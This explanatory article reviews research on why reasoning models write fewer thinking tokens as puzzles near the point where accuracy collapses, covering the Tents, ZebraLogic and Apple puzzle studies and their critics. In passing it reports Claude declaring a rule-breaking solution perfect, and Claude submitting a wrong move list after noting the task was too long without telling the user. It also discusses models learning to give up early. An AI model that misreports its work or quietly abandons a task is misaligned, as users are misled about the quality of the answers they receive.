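# Why reasoning models spend fewer thinking tokens as problems approach failure

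## Thinking tokens and the possible reasons for spending fewer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers, such as trying an approach, checking a step, or going back and starting again. The tokens in this work are its thinking tokens. OpenAI calls them "reasoning tokens" in its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. The full text of the thinking on one attempt is a trace, and its length is the number of thinking tokens in it, though some experiments only have a count that also includes the final answer.

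The token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write on one attempt. An attempt that reaches the budget, called a capped run, stops there, often with no answer. A model may well stop much earlier, for example after 900 tokens of a 64,000-token budget. Developers using Anthropic's Claude models could once set a separate limit on thinking; the example in Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide allows 10,000 tokens of thinking inside a 16,000-token response. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject that setting and take a general effort level instead, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. OpenAI also offers effort levels, and describes its models as using fewer tokens on simple tasks and thinking harder on complex ones. Within a given effort level, the model largely determines how long it thinks.

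Long traces come out of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and nothing in the basic recipe asks for length. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model gets a problem, say in mathematics, and writes 16 separate responses. A program checks each final answer and hands out a reward *r*, here simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong (DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the required layout, which can be left aside). Each response then gets a score relative to the others in its group:

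A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right response scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The update makes responses with positive scores more probable and the others less probable. Responses that include checking and backtracking reach the right answer more often, so training reinforces these habits, which makes responses longer. In DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, responses grew steadily longer during training while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through, length and accuracy both jumped.

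If all 16 responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. A reward for correctness alone therefore gives the model no signal about how long to keep thinking on problems it never solves, and it can't counteract any other training pressure that affects those problems.

Reasoning models usually produce longer traces on harder problems. The finished R1 model spends fewer than 100 tokens on 1+1, under 7,000 on simple competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest ones. In some experiments, though, the average length rises only up to a certain difficulty, the peak, and then falls as the problems get harder still. The decline begins near the accuracy collapse, the drop of the model's success rate to near zero, with much of the token budget unused. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made this observation famous.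 *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) had already reported it in OpenAI's o3-mini but not in the other models tested, so not all reasoning models show it.

### Which runs go into the average

"Average trace length" can mean three different things, depending on whether it covers all runs, only the solved ones or only the failed ones. If a share *p* of runs at some difficulty succeeds, with mean length *S*, and the rest fail, with mean length *F*, then

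average over all runs = pS + (1 − p)F

As problems get harder *p* drops, so the overall average can move even if *S* and *F* both stay put.

An average over solved runs cannot show whether token use falls past the accuracy collapse, because no runs are solved there. Near the collapse, it rests on the few attempts that happened to succeed. These limits apply to the DeepSeek figures of 7,000 and 18,000 tokens, which count the thinking that led to correct answers, and to the roughly linear growth that Estermann and Wattenhofer found on solved puzzles. An average over failed runs is less reliable on easy problems, where failures are rare and probably atypical.

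Averaging over all runs or only failed ones can change how much token use appears to fall as problems get harder. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved mathematics problems, sorted into four levels, from problems people have already solved (level 0) to those whose solution would be a major breakthrough (level 3). Over all runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average output was 62,800 tokens at level 0, then 63,500, 61,800 and 54,800 at the next three levels, an overall drop of 13%. Over failed runs alone, the average started at 79,100 and fell at every level to the same 54,800, a drop of 31%. The two averages differ only because the first includes the successful runs at level 0, which were much shorter than the failed ones.

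That successes are shorter than failures is a common finding, and it can look like a contradiction of the whole phenomenon. If a model writes more when it fails, how can its traces shrink as failure becomes certain? The two statements compare different things. One holds the difficulty fixed and compares outcomes; the other lets the difficulty rise. Some invented numbers show them holding together:

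| | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean length, solved runs | 4,000 | 9,000 | none |
| Mean length, failed runs | 14,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Mean length, all runs | 4,500 | 10,500 | 8,000 |

Wherever both outcomes occur, failed runs are longer than solved runs. Failed runs get shorter from left to right. The average over all runs rises and then falls, although neither solved nor failed runs follow that pattern on their own. Much of the rise comes from long failed runs replacing short solved ones.

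*ShorterBetter* (2025) held difficulty fixed by comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem. It drew ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models and kept the problems with mixed results. Wrong responses were longer than right ones by about 5,500 tokens in one model and 5,900 in the other. Other figures pool problems of all difficulties. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on a logic benchmark and found that, excluding runs that hit the token cap, wrong answers were 1.23 times as long as right ones on average. GPT-5's wrong answers were 86% longer than its right ones, and only two models' wrong answers were shorter. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 translate a logic textbook into machine-checkable form, the median failed attempt used four to six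 times as many thinking tokens as the median successful one. These pooled ratios are good evidence that models do not generally stop early when they are failing. They don't show whether this holds for the hardest problems, because a model that failed at great length on middling problems and briefly on the hardest ones would produce the same kind of ratio.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found both patterns in the same data. On a standard set of competition problems, their two small models averaged over 6,000 tokens when wrong and under 3,000 when right. But when the researchers sorted questions by success rate, the longest responses in three of four combinations of model and test set were on questions the model sometimes solved, rather than on those it never solved. However, responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, so the longest failures could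 not have run much longer.

### Five candidate explanations

Words like "recognise", "give up" and "believe" are shorthand below for patterns in what a model writes and when it stops.

The possibility most favourable to the model is that it recognises when a task is infeasible, either because no solution exists or because the model cannot complete the task within its limits, for instance when the full answer would need more tokens than the budget allows. Stopping early would then be sensible. If this is right, trace length should depend on whether the task is feasible, not on how difficult it is. If the model is allowed to give the same solution in a compact form that fits the budget, the fall in thinking tokens should disappear or move to larger problems. The traces should contain remarks that the answer is too long to write out or that no solution exists, and on problems without a solution,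 the short traces should end by correctly stating that there is none. The explanation is much harder to apply where a solution exists and takes only a line to write down.

Another possible reason is that training penalised the model for length. Many developers add a length penalty, a part of the reward that is lower for longer responses, to stop models rambling on easy questions. In the simple form set out in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a right answer gets a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length. Other penalties apply to wrong answers as well. Under those, the 16 wrong responses in the earlier example differ in reward only because of their length, so the update favours the shortest. If the penalty applies only to right answers, all 16 get the same reward, and any shortening on hopeless problems has to carry over from problems the model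 can solve. A hard length limit during training can also work like a penalty because, as *Learning When to Stop* (2025) notes of one such method, a response that is cut off usually has no answer to reward. If length penalties explain the fall in thinking tokens, it should be steeper in a model trained with a heavier penalty, and weak or absent in an otherwise identical model trained without one. Outsiders can rarely test this on commercial models, whose rewards are mostly secret.

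The fall may also be an artefact of truncation or of how runs are counted. Suppose that on a hard problem half the runs would take 20,000 tokens and half 80,000, for a true average of 50,000, but the budget is 64,000. Counting the capped runs as 64,000 tokens gives an average of 42,000. Discarding them, or keeping only runs with a properly formatted answer, gives 20,000, and more long runs are lost as problems get harder. The effect can be large in practice. On one logic benchmark in the study by Kaiser and colleagues, the worst-affected model hit the limit in 86% of its runs. The study therefore reported separately how often a model finishes, how often it is right when it finishes, and how much it writes. If the fall is an artefact, the share of capped or discarded runs should rise where the average starts to fall, and the fall should disappear once every run is counted and the budget is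 larger. Truncation can't fully explain the link between length and failure, though. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), wrong answers were longer than right ones in nearly all models, even well below the length limit.

A model may also have learned to give up, ending an attempt while budget remains and without a solution it is confident in. Unlike a model that recognises an infeasible task, it may stop on a feasible one because progress is slow. We would then expect final answers presented as guesses or partial results, and approaches dropped before they had a fair trial. We would also expect the fall in thinking tokens to appear on problems with short answers, and some extra successes when an experimenter makes the model continue. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggest a possible "frustration" effect. Wang and colleagues prefer a related explanation for their mathematics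 problems, on which models switched strategy more often per thousand tokens as difficulty rose, while some also wrote less in total. They say that models give up on individual reasoning paths more quickly, which is not quite the same as giving up on the problem, since a model can drop one path and try another.

Finally, the model may reach a plausible wrong answer, fail to catch the error when it checks, and stop as it would after a success. Su and colleagues suggest something close to this when they write that models may underestimate a hard problem and answer with "unwarranted confidence", though they also allow that a model may simply lack the knowledge to say more. If this explanation is right, short failures should end in a definite answer without hedging, the model's confidence in that answer should be about as high as in its correct ones, and an instruction to continue should mostly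 produce a restatement. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, it often fixed on a wrong solution early and then used up its remaining tokens anyway. The explanation therefore applies only when the model also accepts the error and stops.

More than one of these five explanations can be true at once, because they describe different kinds of things. A length penalty is part of training, giving up is a behaviour, and truncation is an effect of how token use was measured. A length penalty could well have taught a model to give up, and the model might then write in its trace that the task is too long, which a reader would take for recognition that the task is infeasible. Different models could also shorten their traces for different reasons, and a real fall in token use can look steeper than it is if an experimenter dropped the runs that hit the token cap.

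Stopping early is not always a mistake, either. If a problem has no solution, the best response is to say so briefly. Even on solvable problems, extra tokens may not improve accuracy. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. Length made a clear difference on questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%, where accuracy was highest near the typical length of a correct response and lower for much shorter or longer ones. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. The study only covers lengths the models produced on their own, so it doesn't show whether a run several times longer would have succeeded.

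## The Tents puzzle study of March 2025

Estermann and Wattenhofer, of ETH Zürich, measured how the number of tokens a reasoning model writes changes as a problem grows. They chose a logic puzzle called Tents because it can grow without any change to its rules.

A Tents puzzle is a grid with trees in some of its squares. The player adds one tent for each tree, under these rules:

- Every tent stands directly beside its own tree, horizontally or vertically. It may touch other trees as well.
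- No two tents touch, even diagonally.
- Each row and column contains the number of tents given at its edge.

The prompt in the study includes this 4 by 4 example, shown here with the tents filled in:

| | Column 1 (1 tent) | Column 2 (1 tent) | Column 3 (0 tents) | Column 4 (1 tent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (2 tents) | | tent | tree | tent |
| Row 2 (0 tents) | | tree | | |
| Row 3 (0 tents) | tree | | | |
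| Row 4 (1 tent) | tent | | | |

Row 4 needs one tent, and its only square beside a tree is in column 1, so the tent goes there and column 1 is full. Row 1 needs two tents. Column 1 is full and column 3 holds a tree, so the tents go in columns 2 and 4. The tent in column 4 touches only the tree in row 1, so the tent in column 2 must belong to the tree below it.

Larger grids need more steps of this kind but no new rules. The answer also stays short, since a 10 by 10 solution is 100 digits with some brackets and commas. A model can't run out of room to write that, so answer length can't explain any fall in thinking tokens on Tents.

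Estermann and Wattenhofer also chose Tents because, they wrote, a known algorithm solves it in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of squares. They expected token counts to grow in proportion too. The claim about the algorithm is too strong. De Biasi (2012), in *The Complexity of Camping*, proved that Tents in general is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Estermann and Wattenhofer support their claim with a footnote linking to the puzzle's source code. Rockbox, free software for music players, includes a copy of that code in *tents.c*, where the comment about linear time is only about pairing trees with tents already on the board. To place the tents, the program repeats simple deductions. When these stall, it tries every possible arrangement of the missing tents in a row or column, and the number of arrangements can grow much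 faster than the grid.

The puzzles in the experiment were easier than the general case. They came from the generator in Simon Tatham's Portable Puzzle Collection, which *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) had earlier adapted for testing reinforcement learning. According to the collection's manual page on Tents, no difficulty level requires guesswork or backtracking. A solver who keeps applying the deductions correctly will therefore finish a grid of any size, so when a model stops early on a large grid, more of the same work could still solve it.

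### What the four models did

Every model got the same prompt at every size. It contained the rules, the grid as rows of digits, and the numbers for the rows and columns. It also included instructions not to use outside resources or run code, and to return the whole solved grid without explanation. An attempt succeeded only if the grid obeyed every rule. Estermann and Wattenhofer defined the size of a puzzle as rows times columns, so a 10 by 10 grid has size 100.

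The study tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released within a few months of the study and since superseded. The token counts cover both the thinking and the final answer. The researchers had no count of thinking tokens for Gemini, so they used its response time instead, which is a rougher measure because it also depends on server speed.

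R1 and o3-mini's token use on solved puzzles rose roughly linearly with puzzle size. The two lines had very similar slopes, but R1 used more tokens throughout. QwQ's results fitted a line less well, probably because it solved so few of the larger puzzles. These fits may understate how quickly the work grows. If the large puzzles a model solves tend to need fewer steps than others of the same size, a typical large puzzle would take more tokens than the line suggests.

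No model solved a puzzle above size 100. The most successful was o3-mini, followed by R1 and Gemini, while QwQ struggled above size 25.

Estermann and Wattenhofer plotted o3-mini's token use across all sizes, including those it never solved, and found that it peaked near size 100 and then declined. Every run above size 100 failed, so failed runs must have become shorter as the grids grew, unless discarded runs distort the results. The paper doesn't give a token budget or the number of capped runs.

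The other three models did not show this behaviour. Estermann and Wattenhofer do not make this clear in the abstract, where they write, without naming a model, that beyond a critical complexity reasoning effort "does not continue to increase, and may even decrease". QwQ is perhaps the most informative of the three. Its success rate dropped so early that its traces could have shortened over a wide range of puzzles it had little hope of solving, but they saw no such peak and decline. The evidence from Gemini is weaker, since response times could hide a modest fall in tokens.

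### Low, medium and high effort

Estermann and Wattenhofer ran o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. At higher effort, the model used more tokens for each additional square. High effort let it solve puzzles as large as 10 by 10, but also made it use more tokens on small puzzles it could already solve at a lower setting.

How long o3-mini thought depended on its effort setting as well as the puzzle. On grids of the same size, it stopped sooner at low effort than at higher effort, so it could have written much more than it did at the low setting.

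The effort settings could also help distinguish between explanations for the fall in token use. If o3-mini tends to stop at about the same number of tokens regardless of puzzle or effort setting, token use should peak on smaller grids at high effort, where it rises more steeply with grid size. If traces instead shorten once puzzles become too hard for the model, the peak should move to larger grids at high effort, because the model solves larger grids at that setting. The test is less clean if each setting has its own stopping point. Estermann and Wattenhofer discuss how the slopes differ but not whether the peak moves.

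### The word "frustration"

Estermann and Wattenhofer use the term "frustration" effect to mean that greater complexity no longer leads to proportionally more reasoning. They put "frustration" in quotation marks and propose no mechanism. Their definition only restates the curve, and it covers token use that levels off as well as token use that falls. The data fit equally well with a model that has learned to give up, as the everyday sense of the word suggests, and with one that fills in a wrong grid, fails to detect the error and stops.

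Reading the traces might have settled this, but OpenAI hides them for o3-mini and reports only their token counts. The prompt also asked for the answer without explanation, so the only remaining evidence is the failed grids. A complete grid with one broken rule would suggest a real attempt with an undetected mistake, while a half-empty grid or randomly placed tents would look more like giving up. Estermann and Wattenhofer scored each answer only as solved or not solved, so we don't know which kind of failure became more common beyond the peak.

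They also suggest testing how methods for optimising reasoning length, such as O1-Pruner, affect these results, but they make no claim about how OpenAI trained o3-mini. The contrast between the models is consistent with length penalties playing a role, since DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 has none and R1 showed no fall on Tents. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. Shojaee and colleagues also later found the fall in R1 on other puzzles, so its absence on Tents wasn't due to a fixed property of the model.

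The study was also small. Running the models cost about 80 dollars, and the tests covered a single family of puzzles, mostly on the generator's "easy" setting. The paper doesn't state how many puzzles each model attempted at each size, so it is hard to judge how precisely the peak can be located from the data. Wattenhofer's group later tested four newer models on Tents. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), none of them solved a 15 by 15 grid, yet three used more tokens at that size than on 8 by 8 grids.

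### ZebraLogic and o1's hidden tokens

Grid size is a crude measure of difficulty, because two grids of the same size can require very different amounts of deduction. A month before the Tents study, *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) used a measure closer to the reasoning itself. Each of its 1,000 puzzles describes a row of two to six houses whose occupants differ in two to six attributes, such as name, favourite drink and hobby. The solver works out who has what from clues like "The person who likes milk is Eric". A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10^17 for the largest.

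A large number of possibilities doesn't make a puzzle hard if the clues eliminate them quickly. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran each puzzle 32 times through Z3, a standard program for solving logical constraints, and took the average number of conflicts. A conflict occurs when the program's choices so far contradict each other and it has to go back and change one. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by step-by-step deduction alone, as the Tents puzzles can, while those with many need extensive backtracking.

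OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times what GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote as visible reasoning. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, Lin and colleagues found a steady ratio of about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts the count levelled off, but they did not report a fall. A plateau still means less thinking relative to the work required. If a trace stays at 12,000 tokens, for example, a puzzle with 30 conflicts gets 400 tokens per conflict, and one with 60 gets 200.

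Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have reached the maximum reasoning capacity of a model its size. The plateau isn't enough to establish this, because a length penalty in training or a habit of stopping at a certain length could produce the same curve. The benchmark also may not have included puzzles as hard for o1-preview as the large Tents grids were for o3-mini. o1-preview still solved 17% of the puzzles in the group with the most possible arrangements, at least 10 billion per puzzle. Its token use could have started to fall on puzzles harder than any in the benchmark.

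Lin and colleagues also examined how o1 reasoned, using the short summaries of its thinking that ChatGPT displayed and the explanations that came with its answers. On larger puzzles, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes wrong. In one typical step, o1 ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and correctly concluded that he must live in house 3, but never mentioned house 2. Lin and colleagues describe the models' reasoning on such puzzles as sometimes based on guessing. This is some evidence that o1 stated conclusions with more confidence than its argument supported, but it is weak because the explanation was written after the thinking, and o1 may have ruled out house 2 in the part of the trace that OpenAI kept hidden.

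## Apple's four puzzles and the fall in thinking tokens

OpenAI hides the traces of o1 and o3-mini, but researchers could read those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Shojaee and colleagues used this access in the Apple study. They counted thinking tokens as puzzles grew, as the Tents researchers had, and also checked which solutions Claude tried while thinking. They released the study in June 2025 and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year.

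The models attempted four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Size (N) | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
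| River Crossing | Get actors and their agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | Pairs of actor and agent | Grows roughly in line with N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with N |

The same increase in size lengthens the shortest solution much more in some puzzles than in others. Going from 7 to 10 disks in Tower of Hanoi raises it from 127 moves to 1,023, while the same step in Checker Jumping raises it from 63 to 120.

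### The runs behind each average

Each model attempted the same puzzle 25 times at each size. A program carried out the moves in the answer one by one, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure. Zero accuracy over 25 attempts doesn't prove that the model can never solve the puzzle, since a model with a true success rate of 11% would still fail all 25 about one time in twenty.

The study has token curves for five reasoning models: o3-mini at medium effort, o3-mini at high effort, R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are not five independent results, because two come from the same model at different settings, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. If all five curves have the same shape, the agreement is between three developers' training methods.

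The token budget was 64,000 for Claude and the DeepSeek models. Shojaee and colleagues don't give a budget for o3-mini, but Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that began as a joke, puts it at 100,000.

The prompts instructed models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their thinking. On a 10-disk Hanoi puzzle, each solution considered would add at least 1,023 moves to the trace. A model that didn't follow this instruction on large puzzles would have much shorter traces, even if it had thought just as carefully in other ways.

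### Where accuracy collapses and where token use peaks

Claude solved the 5-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models still succeeded more than half the time on Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves. They failed far sooner on River Crossing. Claude could not solve the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves, and typically got no further than the fourth move before breaking a rule. Blocks World accuracy fell more gradually, as Hongsup Shin (2025) noted in a review for the Austin ML Journal Club, and reached zero beyond about 40 blocks.

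The number of moves alone doesn't determine where accuracy collapses. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, gives the simpler explanation that Hanoi only requires carrying out a short, well-known procedure, while River Crossing requires a search through many possible moves, most of which don't lead to a solution. Chan also points out that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, under the puzzle's more common names.

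Thinking tokens at first rose roughly in proportion to puzzle size, peaked near the accuracy collapse, and fell on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues describe the fall as most pronounced in o3-mini, at both effort settings, and less severe in Claude, but they don't offer a reason for the difference. A heavier length penalty in o3-mini's training could explain it, but so could other differences between how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models. A length penalty explains R1's behavior less well, since its traces also got shorter even though its published training recipe doesn't include one.

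Whether thinking tokens peak before or after accuracy collapses matters for the explanations. If models cut their thinking short before they start failing, the shorter traces might be causing some of the failures. If the peak comes later, the models are already failing almost every time while their traces are still getting longer, so less thinking can't be what made them start failing. Shojaee and colleagues say only that the two points closely correspond. An informal re-run of the Hanoi test, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* (2025), found the peak at around 9 to 11 disks in the models it covered. In the Apple study, the solutions in Claude's traces were almost all wrong from 8 disks onwards. The peak on Hanoi may therefore come slightly after the collapse, though the two tests did not necessarily use the same models or settings.

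The averages also hide a lot of variation. The paper's appendix plots every run separately, and Shin points out that some failed runs used few tokens while others used enormous numbers. The average can therefore fall because more runs are short, even if the short and long runs stay the same length. Suppose that failed runs use either 2,000 or 20,000 tokens. If a fifth of them are short at one puzzle size and three fifths are short at the next, the average falls from 16,400 to 9,200.

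If all runs shortened smoothly, that would suggest that difficulty gradually affects how long a model thinks, whereas a growing share of quick failures would suggest that the model sometimes takes a different approach from the start, perhaps because it judges the task infeasible or has learned to give up on similar-looking tasks. The wide spread that Shin describes is closer to the second pattern, but it doesn't establish that the runs fall into two separate groups.

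### What the revision removed and reworded

In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, which critics had said required answers too long to write out. They also removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with the boat they used. They still report the fall in thinking tokens, including in the abstract.

The NeurIPS version describes the results more cautiously than the June version. In June, the paper said that the models reduced their thinking while operating well below their length limits; the NeurIPS version says "mostly" well below. It also describes accuracy as collapsing to near zero rather than to zero. The original appendix described the rise and fall in thinking tokens as consistent across R1, Claude and o3-mini, but the revised appendix reports it in most experiments. So at least some combinations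 of model and puzzle have no clear fall.

The removals leave less evidence on two of the puzzles. If token use on Hanoi peaks at 9 to 11 disks, as in the re-run, a test that ends at 12 disks covers only one to three sizes beyond the peak. If individual traces at one size have a standard deviation of 10,000 tokens, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 2,000, so a mild fall over one or two sizes could easily be chance.

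River Crossing is even weaker evidence. Only the puzzles with two to five pairs remain, and the boat holds two people for up to three pairs but three people for four or more. Four pairs can cross in nine moves with the bigger boat, while three pairs need 11 with the smaller one. A model that wrote less for four pairs than for three might have done so because the puzzle was easier.

The evidence therefore comes mostly from Checker Jumping and Blocks World, where the removals changed nothing. These puzzles are also better for judging the explanations, because their answers stay fairly short. Ten checkers of each colour take 120 moves, about as many as Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. If traces get shorter on these puzzles, the reason can't be that the answer won't fit in the token budget.

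Shojaee and colleagues also say in the revision, but not in the June version, that they kept only runs that followed the requested format, including a list of moves and some reasoning steps. This filter could distort the curves in either direction. Capped runs usually lack a final list of moves, so the filter would tend to remove them and make token use look lower on hard puzzles. It would also tend to remove the shortest runs, which go straight to an answer without reasoning steps, and so hide part of a real fall. The number of runs removed at each size would show which effect was larger.

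### Right and wrong solutions in Claude's traces

Shojaee and colleagues studied the content of only Claude's thinking traces. A program searched each trace for complete lists of moves, tested them, and recorded how far through the trace each one appeared. If the same list appeared more than once, only the first appearance counted.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early, then explored wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it explored wrong solutions first and found a correct one late in the trace. Beyond the point where accuracy collapsed, it found no correct solutions. On Tower of Hanoi, the share of correct solutions tended to drop or fluctuate as the trace went on with one to three disks, and to rise slightly with four to seven. With eight or more, it stayed near zero throughout.

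These results help explain why traces get longer at first. If the correct solution comes later on harder puzzles, a model that keeps going until it finds one will write more. The results don't explain the fall as easily. Beyond the collapse, a model that stopped only when it had found a correct solution would keep writing until it ran out of its token budget, so something else must end those runs.

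Shojaee and colleagues say that a failing Claude often fixates on an early wrong answer and wastes the remaining token budget, which seems to contradict their main finding of unused budget. The two statements are consistent if "remaining budget" means the rest of the trace rather than the rest of the 64,000 tokens. They measured positions as a fraction of each trace's length, so a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace and one after 3,000 tokens of a 30,000-token trace both appear at 10%. A model could fixate in this sense whether its traces were getting longer or shorter.

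Counting only first appearances also makes fixation look stronger. If Claude writes a wrong solution early and then copies it out five more times while checking it, that is fixation, and the analysis records one early wrong solution and nothing afterwards. But it records the same thing if Claude spends the rest of the trace on partial attempts that never become a complete list, which isn't really fixation.

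Fixation only partly supports the explanation that models wrongly believe they have finished. It shows that Claude kept a wrong answer, but not that Claude stopped thinking because of it.

An appendix includes an example of a model stopping after wrongly judging its answer correct. Working on River Crossing with two pairs, Claude rejects three legal openings as rule violations. It then tries a sequence that does break the rules, since the third move leaves actor 1 with agent 2 while agent 1 is on the other bank. Claude misses the violation, declares the solution perfect and submits it. The explanation predicts this kind of unhedged wrong answer. However, this is a single trace that the researchers chose to print, and it comes from the smallest River Crossing puzzle in the study. It shows that this kind of error happens, but not that it becomes more common or occurs sooner as puzzles get harder.

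Another trace in the same appendix shows that having an answer isn't enough to make Claude stop. On Hanoi with two disks, Claude finds the correct three-move solution almost immediately, then rechecks it repeatedly, at one point remarking that it is overthinking. For false confidence to explain the shorter traces on the hardest puzzles, Claude would have to recheck less on those than on easier ones. Shojaee and colleagues could test this with the traces they already have by measuring whether the number of tokens between the first appearance of the submitted answer and the end of the trace shrinks beyond the peak.

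The trace analysis is also limited as evidence about the fall because it used traces from Claude, the model with the mildest fall. The strongest fall was in o3-mini, whose traces nobody outside OpenAI could read. Fixation in Claude may have little to do with whatever shortens o3-mini's traces.

### The claim of a "fundamental scaling limitation"

Shojaee and colleagues infer a "fundamental scaling limitation" in how reasoning models think from the falling curves. They have some grounds for a general claim, since the fall appears in models from three developers and on more than one puzzle. They also gave models the complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The algorithm should have helped if the difficulty had been in working out a method.

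However, the curves only show how long the models thought, and o3-mini's effort settings on Tents showed that a model can be capable of thinking for longer than it does. The difference between o3-mini and Claude also suggests that the size of the fall depends on a model's training. If training could reduce or remove the limitation, it would be a real weakness of these models but not a fundamental one.

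The inference also depends on the idea that models "fail to take advantage" of the unused budget, which implies that using it would have helped. Some of the study's own results suggest otherwise. When Shojaee and colleagues gave models many attempts at the hardest puzzles and counted any correct attempt as a success, reasoning and non-reasoning models still failed, however much computation they used. In Claude's traces on large Hanoi puzzles, solutions late in the trace were no better than early ones. Neither result shows what would have happened if a single trace had continued for another 30,000 tokens, but they make it plausible that the models lost very little by stopping early.

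Shojaee and colleagues call the number of thinking tokens "reasoning effort", which may make the fall seem more significant than it is. Their measure counts rechecking a finished answer as effort, just as it counts working towards a new one. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in some open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). If much of a long trace has little effect on the answer, a shorter trace may contain just as much useful work.

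Evidence also suggests that models use a different method on large puzzles, which would make a single curve misleading. In the June version, models sometimes made their first mistake before move 50 on a 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, although they made more than 100 correct moves with 8 disks. A model that followed the same procedure equally reliably should get about as far in both cases. When Chan repeated the Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, stated the algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working through it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke saw R1 start to look for shortcuts past eight or nine disks. The Hanoi curve may therefore measure models carrying out a procedure on small puzzles and trying to avoid carrying it out on large ones.

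Chan sees this as good judgment by the models. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, likewise argue that the test's design confounds the conclusion about an intrinsic limit. These objections are strong enough that the fall in thinking tokens on Hanoi can't support a claim about reasoning models in general. But noticing that a task is too long is good judgment only if the model then says so or offers something useful instead, and Claude submitted a wrong list of moves in the requested format.

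Chan looked closely only at Hanoi and River Crossing, and expected similar problems in the other two puzzles, Checker Jumping and Blocks World, without testing them. Those two have solutions at every size in the study and don't require thousands of moves, so a fall in thinking tokens on them is harder to explain as a sensible response to the task. The critics have addressed this part of the Apple result least.

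## Long Tower of Hanoi answers, token caps and what gets counted

Critics of the Apple study have their strongest case in Tower of Hanoi, because its answers get so long. Long answers could make thinking tokens fall in three ways. A model might work out how many moves the solution takes but not write them all out. The fall would then be real, but caused by the length of the answer. A model might also stop listing moves in its thinking and list them only in its final answer, so that thinking tokens fall while the total keeps rising. Or long attempts might hit the token budget and be left out of the average, lowering it even though no attempt had become shorter.

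### How many tokens the answer needs

In the format that Shojaee and colleagues asked for, a move is three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. That comes to about ten tokens. For *N* disks, one complete list therefore takes about

10(2^N − 1) tokens

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) used this estimate to work out which puzzles a model could answer at all. The last column below doubles the estimate because Apple's prompt asked for the complete list of moves in the thinking and again in the final answer.

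| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
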